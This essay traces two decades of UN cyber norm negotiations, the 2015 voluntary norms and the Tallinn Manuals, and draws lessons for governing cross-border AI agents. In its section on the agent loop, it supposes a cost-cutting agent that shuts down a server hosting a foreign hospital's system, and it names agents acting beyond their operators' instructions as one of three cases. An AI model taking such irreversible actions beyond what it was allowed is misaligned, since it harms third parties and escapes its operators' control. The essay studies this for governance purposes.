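# What two decades of cyber norm negotiation teach about governing AI agents

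## What a cyber norm is, what an AI agent is, and why the two are compared

A cyber norm is a voluntary, non-binding standard for what states should and should not do with information and communications technologies (ICT, the United Nations' term for cyber). The subject reached the UN in 1998, when Russia introduced a resolution on it in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, count six small expert groups and two larger working groups that worked on the subject from 2004 onwards. These groups produced eleven norms and the position that existing international law applies to states' use of ICT. A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has continued the talks since 2026.

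An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and taking actions with limited human supervision. It may run in one country and change things on computers in another, so one country's law may not cover all the harm it does. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article by staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, argues that governments should not overlook existing law, norms and accountability mechanisms, including the UN's cyber norms. The record of those norms shows how far governments can rely on them, but understanding it requires some terms from international law.

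### Treaty, custom, norm and manual

A treaty is a written agreement between states. Customary law needs no document. *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2016) describes it as a practice that states follow uniformly enough over time that they come to accept it as law. A voluntary norm is a text that states agree on while declaring that it creates no legal duty. An expert manual is written by lawyers, not states. For instance, NATO funded the Tallinn Manual on cyber warfare, but an independent group of experts wrote it, and it records their view of what existing law requires.

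| | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that negotiate and join it | The states that joined | The state must stop and make good the harm |
| Customary law | States, through practice they accept as law | States in general | The state must stop and make good the harm |
| Voluntary norm | States, by agreeing on a text | Nobody, in law | Criticism and loss of standing; a legal claim only if the act also breaks a treaty or custom |
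| Expert manual | Legal experts | Nobody | Nothing, unless the act breaks the law that the manual describes |

The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) says that norms reflect the international community's expectations and let it assess what states do. They do not change states' binding obligations, and they are not meant to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. On a strict reading, this means that a state that ignores a norm going beyond the law has done nothing prohibited.

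Social scientists use the word "norm" in a more demanding sense. The political scientist Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, adopts the standard definition, "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity." Finnemore and the lawyer Duncan Hollis had earlier split that definition into four ingredients:

- Identity: the group to which the norm applies, whose members must see themselves as belonging to it.
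- Behaviour: the specific thing that members should do or refrain from doing.
- Propriety: the basis on which the group counts the behaviour as right or wrong, which may be law but may also be politics, culture or professional standards.
- Collective expectation: a belief that members actually share. One member's announcement is not enough.

Commercial espionage illustrates the test. The United States long told other governments that hacking foreign firms to help one's own was wrong, but in Finnemore's account this created no norm. A norm began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on. Finnemore and Hollis noted in 2016 that experts still disagreed about whether China meant it, but the pair did not dismiss insincere promises. The Soviet Union accepted human rights commitments in the Helsinki Accords of 1975 without intending to honour them, yet campaigners could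 still use the text to press it to comply.

So a UN document can specify an identity (states) and a behaviour (not interfering with other countries' power grids) and still leave open whether governments expect one another to comply. A cyber norm in the UN's sense may therefore not be a norm in Finnemore's, and only governments' conduct can show whether it is. Her account also separates norms from principles, which state a goal but are often vague about who must do what. Governments like principles because that vagueness spares them scrutiny. A declaration that AI agents should be safe would be a principle until it named the people who had to make them safe.

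### How the UN groups reach a text

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) begins with a General Assembly resolution that sets its task. According to *UN First Committee Processes on Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (Kumar and Brown, 2020), states apply for a seat, the UN Secretary-General chooses among them, considering regional balance and past involvement, and each chosen state nominates an expert. If all the experts agree on a report, it goes to the General Assembly for endorsement. *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (UNODA, 2019), a fact sheet from the UN's disarmament office, lists 15 members for the first cyber group and 25 for the groups from 2016 onwards. Each of the first five groups met four times. A group of 25 leaves 168 of the UN's 193 member states without an expert in it; the last GGE held informal consultations for them.

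An Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) is open to every member state, so it works more slowly and involves much more discussion. Dominioni and Persi Paoli count 3,210 statements by states across the 11 sessions of the group that sat from 2021 to 2025. Companies, academics and campaign groups could speak in sessions set aside for them, but only states negotiated the text. Dominioni and Persi Paoli note that because the group worked by consensus, its reports could not fully reflect every view delegates put forward.

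Under the consensus rule, a group adopts a text only if the chair asks for objections and no participating state raises one. Consensus differs from unanimity because a state may dislike parts of a text, let it pass and explain its reservations afterwards, according to *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for student conferences. But each state holds a veto. In 2013 Syria, Iran and North Korea used theirs to stop a diplomatic conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty. *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* recounts that supporters then took the treaty to the General Assembly, which can vote, and won by 154 to 3 with 23 abstentions.

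The UN guide gives a practical reason for consensus: Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, and a state that voted against one is less likely to carry it out. But consensus also lets any single government strike out a sentence. Two of the six GGEs failed to agree, one with 15 members and one with 25, while both OEWGs produced reports even though every UN member could object. Eight groups is a small sample, but it suggests that the number of possible vetoes matters less than the content of the text. The UN plan for the Global Mechanism keeps the consensus rule for all the mechanism's decisions.

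### Who answers for harm: a poisoned river

Suppose two states share a river, and a treaty obliges each of them not to poison it. Then chemicals from upstream kill the fish in the downstream state. The law of state responsibility determines what the downstream state may demand. The UN's International Law Commission set out this law in its 2001 *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law.

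The downstream state first has to trace the chemicals to a particular plant, which is factual attribution. Legal attribution means determining whether the plant's conduct counts as the upstream state's. If a ministry runs the plant, it does, even if the manager was acting on the job but against orders. If a private company runs it, the discharge counts as the state's act only if the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the government later adopts the discharge as its own. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. It must then stop, promise not to repeat the act if circumstances require it, and make full reparation by restoring the river, paying compensation or, where neither can make good the injury, apologising.

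Now suppose the company acted alone, but inspectors had known for months that its tank was leaking and did nothing. The upstream state may still have breached its duty of due diligence, which is the duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory. If so, it is responsible for its own failure to act, not for the company's discharge. This duty is well established for rivers, but states have not agreed that it legally binds them for computer networks, and the United Nations report of 2025 still lists due diligence as a topic for further discussion. The eleven voluntary norms include a similar one, that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts with ICT.

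If the upstream state is responsible and refuses to put things right, the downstream state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. For example, it might close its port to upstream barges that have a treaty right to dock there. Under the Articles, countermeasures must aim to bring the other state back into compliance, be proportionate to the injury and not involve force. The injured state must first call on the other state to comply, give notice of its countermeasures and offer to negotiate, though it may skip the notice and the offer when it has to act urgently to preserve its rights. It may act only against the responsible state, so if the chemicals came from a third country, closing the port is itself a breach. That mistake is easy to make in cyberspace. Finnemore and Hollis mention Solar Sunrise, an intrusion that the United States thought was the work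 of a state until it turned out that three teenagers were responsible.

### The agent loop and the three cases

A chatbot answers a question and stops, while an agent repeatedly plans, chooses a tool, acts and checks the result. For example, a firm might tell an agent to cut the firm's bill for rented servers.

1. The agent drafts a plan, beginning with a search for servers that nobody uses.
2. It chooses a tool, in this case the hosting company's control interface.
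3. It acts, by sending a command that shuts one server down.
4. It checks the result by reading the reply and the new cost estimate.
5. It revises the plan in light of the result and goes round again, until it judges the goal met or a person stops it.

A person set the goal, and perhaps some limits, but nobody approved the individual commands. If the agent misreads a reply at the checking step, it bases its next plan on the error. If one of the "unused" servers turns out to hold a foreign hospital's appointment system, the agent has caused harm in another country before anyone at the firm knows. Just Security identifies agents of this type, which use outside systems or write and run code, as the ones whose actions can directly affect digital and physical infrastructure in unpredictable ways.

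Harm from agents raises different legal questions depending on who meant what. Three cases cover most of the ground:

1. **An agent run by or for a state**, such as one that an intelligence service sends into another country's networks.
2. **An agent used by a private party to do harm**, such as one that a criminal group directs at banks abroad.
3. **An agent that does harm against or beyond its operator's instructions**, such as the server agent above.

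The cases can overlap, since an intelligence service's AI agent may also go beyond its instructions. Just Security holds that agents' actions "are not directly attributable to a state" and that states usually answer for foreseeable harm. The first claim is too broad, because a ministry that deploys an agent is as much an organ of the state as the ministry that answered for its plant in the river example. Attributing harm to a state is difficult when a private party misuses an agent, and most difficult when no human intended the harm.

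### Why cyber, and the first reason for doubt

Just Security treats AI agents that act online as part of the ICT environment, which would already bring them under the UN's cyber norms. AI agents also share five features with the software those norms cover, which makes cyber a closer precedent than nuclear arms control. Software changes quickly, so old rules have to be applied to new situations. It is dual-use, since the tools that find flaws for repair also find them for attackers. Its effects cross borders, as when a virus hit some 35,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012 and, according to Finnemore and Hollis, moved the price of hard drives around the world. It is hard to observe from outside. Private firms own most of it, and Finnemore contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which governments own and monopolise.

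A common objection to borrowing lessons in this way is that each new technology is unique. Finnemore and Hollis examined this objection for cyberspace, looking at speed, scale and secrecy among other things, and concluded that people mostly overstated the novelty. Their finding gives some support for applying the lessons to agents, but it cannot settle the question, because agents differ from cyber operations in a way that matters for identity, the first of the four ingredients.

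The UN's cyber norms address states, which also decide whether their intelligence services break into a foreign power grid. But companies make most of the important decisions about AI agents, such as which tools an agent can reach, when it must ask a person, and whether anyone keeps a log. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* acknowledges that international law does not directly bind companies. They also have no vote at the UN. Their role in the Global Mechanism is "strictly consultative", and if one state objects to a company's accreditation, states can admit the company only by consensus.

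Norms can form among companies as well as among states. Finnemore and Hollis list internet providers, hardware makers and software developers among the groups that have them. One of the UN's eleven norms is that states should take reasonable steps to secure the supply chain of ICT products, which in practice means steering private suppliers. But such a norm changes what a company does only if the company's own government writes it into law or presses the company to follow it, and a government that hosts a leading AI company has commercial reasons not to.

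## 1998 to 2015: how states agreed on eleven voluntary norms

### Russia proposes a ban on information weapons

Russia opened the negotiation with a proposal for arms control. In *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*, Lavrov (1998), Russia's ambassador to the UN, forwarded a warning from the foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, that states might create "information weapons" with effects comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. In an attached draft resolution, Ivanov proposed asking governments whether to develop legal regimes to prohibit the most dangerous of these weapons, and whether to set up an international centre to monitor threats.

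Russia softened the text before the General Assembly adopted it. When Russia introduced the resolution in the First Committee on 28 October, the published summary mentioned legal regimes to secure networks and fight crime, but no ban on weapons (United Nations, 1998). The version adopted that December invited views on definitions and on "international principles" (Maurer, 2011), and passed without a vote.

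In *Parabasis* (2018), Tikk and Kerttunen, who advised the Estonian and Finnish experts in later groups, see two aims behind the proposal. Russia wanted to offset the American lead in military computing, which the 1991 Gulf War had made plain. It also wanted to keep control of information at home, after its experience in the Chechen wars. In 1999 Russia accordingly defined information weapons to include tools for mass manipulation of a country's population as well as tools for damaging its systems. Under that definition, a foreign news site might count as a weapon.

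Belarus, Mexico and Brazil liked the idea of a binding regime. The United States replied that it was premature to formulate overarching principles. Britain argued that the law of armed conflict already governed such technologies, and ORF's *The UN and Cyberspace Governance* (2014) attributes the same argument to the United States. Both countries also feared that governments would use an agreement to restrict the free flow of information. The European Union doubted that a disarmament committee was the right place to discuss most of the subject. A set of principles Russia proposed in 1999 received little support, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

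### Why the first expert group failed

The first GGE had 15 members and a Russian chair, Andrey Krutskikh. Its official record lists three sessions between July 2004 and July 2005, although UNODA lists four. The group produced no substantive report. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2005) gives the only official explanation, which is that the experts failed to reach consensus "given the complexity of the issues involved".

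James Lewis, an American researcher and consultant to the next three groups, gives a simpler explanation. In *UN Norms*, a 2026 essay for RUSI, he blames American opposition. The voting record gives his view some support. In October 2005, three months after the group's last session, the United States cast the only vote against Russia's annual resolution, which had always passed without a vote before. Maurer also quotes Richard Clarke, a former White House official, who later wrote that the United States was blocking cyber arms control "almost single-handedly" and that he had rejected the Russian proposal himself.

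Participants described a two-sided disagreement. A. A. Streltsov, a member of the Russian delegation whom Maurer quotes, said the main obstacle was whether existing international law, including international humanitarian law, was sufficient to regulate hostile uses of ICT. Krutskikh reported that even with translation the members "spoke different languages", because they lacked agreed definitions and interpreted international law differently. According to UNODA, the group also discussed whether to consider the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it. In *The Evolution of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Cyber Issues* (2021), Tiirmaa-Klaar, Estonia's expert in the sixth group, blames the Security Council's permanent members collectively and adds that few other governments were interested.

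These accounts are compatible. The United States thought existing law was enough, Russia did not, and under the consensus rule either could prevent a report. Lewis's explanation covers only the American refusal, but Russia could also have given way, as it did eight years later. No published draft shows how close the two sides came. A GGE produces either a consensus report or none, as Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Turning down the heat on cyber norms* points out, so outsiders cannot tell what a failed group had agreed on.

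### 2010 and 2013: a short report, then agreement that law applies

The United States kept voting against the Russian resolution until 2008, while Russia gathered co-sponsors, beginning with China and seven other countries in 2006. Two cyberattack campaigns then drew more attention to the subject. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers spent three weeks flooding its banks, news outlets and government websites with traffic. Similar attacks hit Georgia during its war with Russia in 2008. Tiirmaa-Klaar attributes both campaigns to Russia and notes the irony that attacks on governments' networks increased support for Russia's resolutions.

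American policy changed under President Obama. In November 2009 a Russian delegation held talks in Washington, and two weeks later the United States agreed to discuss cyberwarfare at the UN. In January 2010 the United States circulated a position paper meant to bring the parties closer.

The second GGE again had 15 experts, with Krutskikh again in the chair, but this time they reached consensus. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2010) contains five brief recommendations:

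- further dialogue on norms for states' use of ICT;
- confidence-building measures, including exchanges of views on the use of ICT in conflict;
- exchanges of information on national laws, strategies and technologies;
- help for less developed countries, which Lewis says the South African expert insisted on;
- work on common terms and definitions.

The experts dealt with the dispute over law in two sentences. They wrote that existing agreements include norms relevant to states' use of ICT, and that "additional norms could be developed over time". The United States could point to the first statement and Russia to the second. Tiirmaa-Klaar reports that the group allegedly prepared a longer text and discarded it at the last minute.

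Later in 2010 the United States co-sponsored the Russian resolution for the first time. Maurer found that the sponsors had by then removed the request for definitions, which might have been a step towards an arms control treaty. They had also replaced "international principles" with "international concepts" and "possible measures".

The third GGE, under the Australian diplomat Deborah Stokes, went further. The central finding of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013) is that "International law, and in particular the Charter of the United Nations, is applicable". According to Tikk and Kerttunen, Russia yielded on its claim that states needed a new legal instrument. Tensions between Russia and the United States were relatively low at the time. The two governments had been discussing confidence-building measures since 2011 and agreed to set up a cyber hotline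 modelled on the nuclear one.

Other passages suited Russia and China. The experts wrote that state sovereignty applies to ICT infrastructure on a state's territory, took note of a code of conduct the two countries and their partners had proposed, and repeated that more norms could follow. They also left the question of how the law applies for "further study". Governments could agree that the Charter's ban on force covers cyber operations without agreeing on which operations amount to force. Tikk and Kerttunen write that the 2013 text was perhaps the best balance the talks achieved, but that it settled little.

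### The eleven norms of 2015

The fourth GGE had 20 experts and a Brazilian chair, Carlos Perez. In 2013 the experts had put law and norms under one heading, but this time they put voluntary norms in one section and views on international law in another. Tikk and Kerttunen explain that this was useful because if states failed to agree on how a legal rule applied, nobody could cite that as proof that a new treaty was necessary. It also gave otherwise allied governments a convenient way to disagree about the law.

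The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists the norms as items (a) to (k). Three of them ask states to refrain from something:

- **Territory (c):** Do not knowingly let anyone use your territory for internationally wrongful acts with ICT.
- **Critical infrastructure (f):** Do not carry out or knowingly support ICT activity that violates your international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, or otherwise impairs its service to the public.
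- **Emergency response teams (k):** Do not harm the systems of another state's computer emergency response teams, the specialists who contain attacks, and do not use your own teams for malicious activity abroad.

The other eight ask states to act:

- **Cooperation (a):** Work with other states to make ICT more secure and to prevent harmful practices.
- **Judging incidents (b):** Consider all the relevant information after an incident, including its context, its consequences and the difficulty of attribution.
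- **Crime and terrorism (d):** Consider how best to exchange information, help other states and prosecute terrorist and criminal uses of ICT.
- **Human rights (e):** Respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression.
- **Protection at home (g):** Protect your own critical infrastructure.
- **Requests for help (h):** Respond to appropriate requests from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, including requests to curb attacks that come from your territory.
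- **Supply chain (i):** Take reasonable steps to keep ICT products trustworthy, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions.
- **Vulnerabilities (j):** Encourage people to report security flaws responsibly, and share information about remedies.

Only the norms on critical infrastructure and emergency response teams directly restrict a government's own operations against other states. The rest mostly concern protection, cooperation and the conduct of people on a state's territory. The experts added that developing countries might first need to acquire the capacity to implement the norms.

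### How qualifiers narrowed two of the norms

Suppose that malware wipes the control computers of an electricity company and a region loses power. A government that wants to accuse another of breaking the norm on critical infrastructure has to show several things:

1. The other state carried out the operation or knowingly supported those who did. Proof that the attackers worked from its territory may not be enough.
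2. The operation was "contrary to its obligations under international law".
3. The state intended the damage. If the malware was meant for a different target and spread by accident, the accused state has a defence.
4. The company counts as critical infrastructure. The experts agreed on no common list, and only suggested that states volunteer their own categories.

The reference to international law narrows the norm most. The norm applies only to operations that are already unlawful, so a government with an active cyber force gives up no option it considers lawful. In war, for instance, humanitarian law may permit an attack on a power station that supplies an army. In peacetime, states disagree about which intrusions are unlawful. Tikk and Kerttunen note that Britain later came to treat sovereignty as a principle of international law, not a rule that states can break. A British government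 could therefore consider an intrusion lawful even if its target saw it as a violation.

The norm also doesn't clearly cover preparation for an attack. An intruder who leaves dormant malware in a power grid has neither damaged the grid nor impaired its service. Lewis proposes a new norm against placing such malware in peacetime, which would be largely unnecessary if the existing norm clearly covered the practice.

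The wording on territory became weaker in one respect between 2013 and 2015. In 2013 the experts wrote that states "should seek to ensure" that non-state actors did not use their territory for unlawful uses of ICT. A government that never looked for attackers could be at fault for not making that effort. Under the 2015 norm, states should not "knowingly" allow such use, so an accused government can answer that it did not know.

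The norm's description of the acts it covers also changed, from "unlawful use" to "internationally wrongful acts", which under the law of state responsibility normally means breaches of international law by states. Read strictly, the norm might not cover a criminal gang that attacks foreign hospitals for its own profit. The experts probably did not intend that reading, because in the section on international law they wrote of non-state actors committing such acts and kept the older phrase "should seek to ensure".

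The norm on requests for help closes part of the gap. Once the victim has sent the host government the addresses of the attacking machines, the host can less easily claim ignorance. But the host need only respond to "appropriate" requests, with due regard for sovereignty, and the norm sets no deadline or standard of proof. The experts also wrote, in their report's section on law, that states should substantiate their accusations. That protects innocent governments but burdens victims whose evidence comes from intelligence they do not want to reveal.

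GGE meetings are closed, so the public record does not show which delegation asked for which word, but governments' known positions suggest why loose wording helped. According to Tikk and Kerttunen, the United States and Britain did not accept due diligence as an established legal obligation, while Germany and most of the EU did. Both camps could accept a voluntary norm that applied only to activity a state knew about. Such a norm also spared poorer states a duty to monitor networks when they lacked the means.

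The experts drafted the section on law in a similar way. They noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, which limit whom and what an army may attack and how much harm it may do to civilians, but did not name international humanitarian law, the source of all four. Tiirmaa-Klaar recalls one expert arguing that a reference to that law would legitimise military uses of cyberspace, a long-standing Chinese position. On self-defence, the experts took the phrase "inherent right" from the Charter but wrote of a right "to take measures consistent with international law". Lewis explains such wording by saying that "precision is the enemy of agreement". In The Cipher Brief, he recalled that the dispute over law nearly caused the 2015 group to fail, and that a passage on countermeasures was not agreed partly because time ran out.

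### Why the experts agreed

The groups' small size helped, but it cannot explain the result alone. The group that failed in 2005 and the group that succeeded in 2010 were the same size and had the same chair. In a small closed group, people who knew each other could bargain over wording. Krutskikh and his American counterpart, Michele Markoff, had worked on disarmament since the Cold War, and both sat in the groups of 2005, 2010 and 2015. The members were experts in name but represented their governments, and they had to fit each report into 7,000 words, according to CSIS's *Sustaining Progress in International Negotiations on Cybersecurity*.

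Companies had no part in the drafting. Lewis writes that states at first unanimously opposed their participation. In 2013 a large American technology company gave a dinner for the negotiators at Germany's UN mission. When the host invited the guests to speak, nobody did, and the dinner ended soon afterwards.

Making the norms voluntary resolved the old dispute over a treaty. The United States and its allies could accept norms that created no legal duties, and Russia could treat them as a first step, since the text left room for more. Governments could also agree to use existing law as a base. They had already accepted the UN Charter, so they could readily affirm it as long as the experts did not spell out how it applied to particular operations.

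Consensus depended less on good relations between the great powers than the 2013 agreement suggests. The 2015 group reached consensus after Russia invaded Ukraine and the high-level American–Russian cyber dialogue stopped. Christopher Painter, the first American cyber envoy, told Tiirmaa-Klaar that both countries still saw value in a framework of norms and in continuing the talks.

They could see that value partly because the talks did not threaten what they most wanted to keep. Lewis lists what the groups left out:

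- **Espionage.** UN negotiations routinely exclude it, and the word does not appear in the 2015 report.
- **Cybercrime.** It belongs to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. The 2015 experts called for cooperation against criminals but did not want to duplicate work under way elsewhere.
- **Most offensive operations.** The experts treated them only in general terms. Lewis writes that no major power was willing to renounce them, and that some Western governments were content with the deadlock over the law of armed conflict because it left their freedom of action intact.

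### Did the exclusions cost the norms their relevance?

Lewis argues that these exclusions made agreement possible but kept the groups from dealing with the most important threats to peace in cyberspace. The first claim is well supported, since the next GGE tried to settle in more detail how international law applies, including self-defence and countermeasures, and ended in 2017 without a consensus report. Years before Lewis's essay, Tikk and Kerttunen had also concluded that the GGEs never had a real prospect of dealing with acute questions of hard security.

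Leaving out espionage did much more harm than leaving out cybercrime, which mattered little because states later agreed on a binding convention against it in another UN forum. A spy who breaks into a power company to read its files may begin with the same steps as a saboteur who means to shut it down, so the company cannot easily tell which one it has found. The norms' only guidance for that situation is to consider all relevant information. The same gap would apply to AI agents that intelligence services use for spying.

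Lewis's charge about offensive operations is only partly right. The norms do address attacks on critical infrastructure and on emergency response teams, though the experts qualified those norms heavily. Because its own expert accepted the text, a state that blacks out a foreign city in peacetime has to deny the act or explain why it was lawful.

Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher who followed the later UN talks, defends the norms more generally in Wired-Gov's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* (2025). She argues that without shared understandings of responsible behaviour, however limited, the risk of escalation will grow. This is plausible, because a government that knows what its rival regards as unacceptable is less likely to cross that line by mistake. But her argument depends on what would happen without the norms, which no one can observe. Tikk and Kerttunen go further,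 claiming that the recommended measures would solve most cybersecurity problems if states implemented them. Much of that benefit would come from ordinary work such as fixing flaws and answering requests for help, which states can do without first agreeing about war or espionage.

Lewis himself accepts that norms create a framework for stability in the long term, even though states often violate them. The framework has at least lasted as a basis for negotiation. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* counts the reports of 2010, 2013 and 2015 among the agreements on which the permanent UN body builds. Governments still disagree about whether to add norms or negotiate a binding treaty, but they now start from an agreed text, which the experts of 2004 lacked.

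## 2009 to 2026: experts write manuals on how existing law applies

When the UN's experts agreed in 2013 that international law applies to states' use of ICT, they did not say how. By then, a group of lawyers meeting in Tallinn had spent three years on that question. Their answers are not binding, but they were far more specific than anything the UN groups produced, and governments have been accepting, rejecting and amending them since.

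### How the lawyers worked

In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, Estonia, invited independent experts to write a manual on the law of cyber warfare. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, directed the work. The resulting *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* notes that NATO accredits the centre but does not fund it. Eleven countries, including Estonia, Germany and the United States, sponsored the centre at the time. The experts could use as models the manuals other lawyers had published on naval warfare in 1994 and on air and missile warfare in 2009.

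The Tallinn experts wrote short rules, each with a long commentary explaining its legal basis and recording where they disagreed. They adopted a rule only if every member of the group agreed that it reflected existing law, and they left out what they thought the law ought to be. Schmitt writes in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* that they set out majority and minority positions, noted even splits and views held by only a few of them, and tried to include states' views that none of them shared. Observers from bodies such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) joined the discussions but had no veto.

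The rules are broad because a single expert could block a rule, as Just Security acknowledges. All the experts agreed, for example, that an army may not launch cyber attacks against civilians, but they disagreed about which operations are attacks. UN negotiators used broad wording in much the same way. But the experts recorded their disagreements in the manual, whereas a GGE that failed to agree published nothing of substance. Readers of the manual can therefore see which questions are unsettled and what the competing answers are.

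The *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2013, covered the use of force and armed conflict, so it contained little on espionage, theft of trade secrets or crime. Because governments deal with incidents below the level of force every day, the centre began work that same year on an edition that would also cover peacetime. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* replaced the first edition in 2017.

| | First edition (2013) | Second edition (2017) |
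|---|---|---|
| Rules | 95 | 154, including revised rules from the first edition |
| Scope | Use of force and armed conflict | Also peacetime law, including sovereignty, state responsibility, human rights and the law of the sea |
| Authors | 20 experts | A new group of about 20 for the peacetime rules; the first group approved changes to its own |
| Role of states | Kept their distance | Commented unofficially on drafts |
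| Date of the law described | Mid-2012 | June 2016 |

For the second edition, the Dutch foreign ministry arranged a consultation known as the Hague Process. Delegations from more than 50 states and international organisations attended three two-day sessions, on the understanding that nobody would attribute their comments to them. Some governments also sent written comments, and the experts refined the text in response.

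### Can a cyber operation breach sovereignty?

Suppose a military cyber unit breaks into the servers of a foreign pension agency and deletes the records of two million pensioners. The computers still run and nobody gets hurt, but the agency pays no pensions for the six weeks it needs to rebuild the files. Governments generally agree that a state has sovereignty over computers on its territory, but they disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that an operation like this can breach, or only a principle from which other rules follow.

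The Tallinn 2.0 experts treated sovereignty as a rule that an operation could breach by causing enough harm on another state's territory or by interfering with functions that belong to government. They agreed that physical damage was enough, but disagreed about operations that leave the equipment working. One of their examples of interference was deleting data that a state needs to deliver social services, which fits the pension case almost exactly.

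Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, rejected this view in a speech in May 2018. He accepted that sovereignty is fundamental to international law, but did not think it creates a specific ban on cyber operations beyond the existing ban on intervening in another state's affairs. In 2019 the Dutch government took the opposite view, telling its parliament that respect for sovereignty is an obligation in its own right. France's armed forces ministry went further that year, saying that any unauthorised entry by a state into French systems may breach French sovereignty. The African Union's common position of 2024 is at least as strict, treating such entry as unlawful however little harm it does.

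These views lead to different results for the pension agency:

- If the African Union is right, the unit acts unlawfully as soon as it enters the servers, even if it deletes nothing. France's position points the same way.
- If the Tallinn experts and the Dutch are right, the deletion is unlawful because it stops the government from paying pensions. The entry alone may not be.
- If Britain is right, the victim has to prove a prohibited intervention, which means coercion over something a state may decide for itself. That is fairly easy if the attackers demanded a change of policy. If they demanded nothing, the victim must argue that stopping pensions is coercive in itself.

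A victim state that can show a breach may demand reparation and take countermeasures. Without a breach, it can respond only in ways that are lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats. On the British view, however, it could also enter the attackers' servers without breaching their state's sovereignty. That freedom probably explains much of the view's appeal to a government with a capable cyber force.

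The strict view has a different weakness in that it makes ordinary cyber espionage unlawful. Governments routinely spy on one another's networks, and they rarely describe being spied on as a breach of international law. A rule is hard to call customary law when states so often act against it.

Most NATO members now treat sovereignty as a rule, as the Dutch do, while Britain, with some support from the United States, does not. This finding comes from a 2026 survey of the allies' published positions by Agnes Kasper, who heads the CCDCOE's law branch, and Karine Veersalu, summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. The survey also found that the allies' practical conclusions overlap. Most would probably treat an operation that caused substantial harm as a breach, but not one with negligible effects. They would judge anything in between, such as the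 pension case, by its scale and severity, so two governments that both call sovereignty a rule could still disagree about the pensions.

Britain has narrowed the gap with its allies. Suella Braverman, a later attorney general, argued in 2022 that an operation can be prohibited intervention if it coercively prevents a state from providing essential services such as medical care or energy. If Britain defines coercion broadly enough, it would condemn many of the same operations as its allies, though under a different rule.

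The question now also affects what governments let companies do. Roussey (2026) argues in *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations* that, from France's perspective, it is unacceptable to let private actors "hack back", or break into the systems of those who attacked them. A government that regards entry alone as a breach has reason to object when another government licenses companies to break in.

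### Is data an object that the law of war protects?

Suppose that the two countries are at war when the unit deletes the pension records. International humanitarian law forbids armies to attack civilian objects. Whether the deletion breaks that ban depends on what "attack" and "object" mean in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

The treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". In the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), the lawyer Rain Liivoja ranks the ways of applying this definition to cyber operations from narrow to broad. The table applies each of these to the pension agency.

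| What counts as an attack | Who supports this reading | Deleting the pension records |
|---|---|---|
| An operation expected to cause injury, death or physical damage | All the Tallinn 2.0 experts | Not an attack |
| Also one that makes it necessary to replace physical parts | Most of the experts and, recently, Ukraine | Not an attack |
| Also one that disables a system without physical damage | A minority of the experts | Arguably an attack, since the system can no longer pay pensions |
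| Also one that only corrupts or destroys data | Several states, in recent years | An attack |

The broadest reading depends on treating data as an object. Most of the Tallinn experts thought data was not an object, because it is intangible and the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty describes an object as visible and tangible. A minority would have protected data whose loss seriously harms civilians. Governments have since disagreed too. France held in 2019 that humanitarian law protects civilian data such as bank records, while Israel said in 2020 that only tangible things are objects.

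On the French view, the unit acted unlawfully unless the pension records made an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, which is unlikely. On the Israeli view, the deletion does not break the ban on attacking civilian objects as long as it has no physical effects. The army would still have a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, but that duty does not forbid the deletion outright.

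The best argument for protecting data is a comparison with paper records. A soldier who burns a pension archive destroys a civilian object, and it seems odd that the same records should lose that protection when they are stored on a computer. The opposing concern is that if all data counted as an object, an army could not delete a hostile post from a civilian website, although armies have long tried to disrupt enemy propaganda. Thanapat Chatinakrob proposed a compromise at a Singapore workshop in April 2026. According to *AI Manual Workshop*, a record of the event by the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law (NUS CIL), the proposal was to give data the same protection as physical infrastructure when it serves a comparable function. The pension records would qualify, but the website post probably would not. Data that serves both soldiers and civilians would remain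 a difficult case.

Liivoja points out that the word "object" was clear enough when the drafters chose it in 1977, and became unclear when digital data became so valuable. So writing rules without reference to any technology did not keep them clear when the technology changed. A treaty amendment could settle the matter, but Liivoja reports that speakers at the CCDCOE's 2026 conference thought broad reform of humanitarian law was unrealistic for now.

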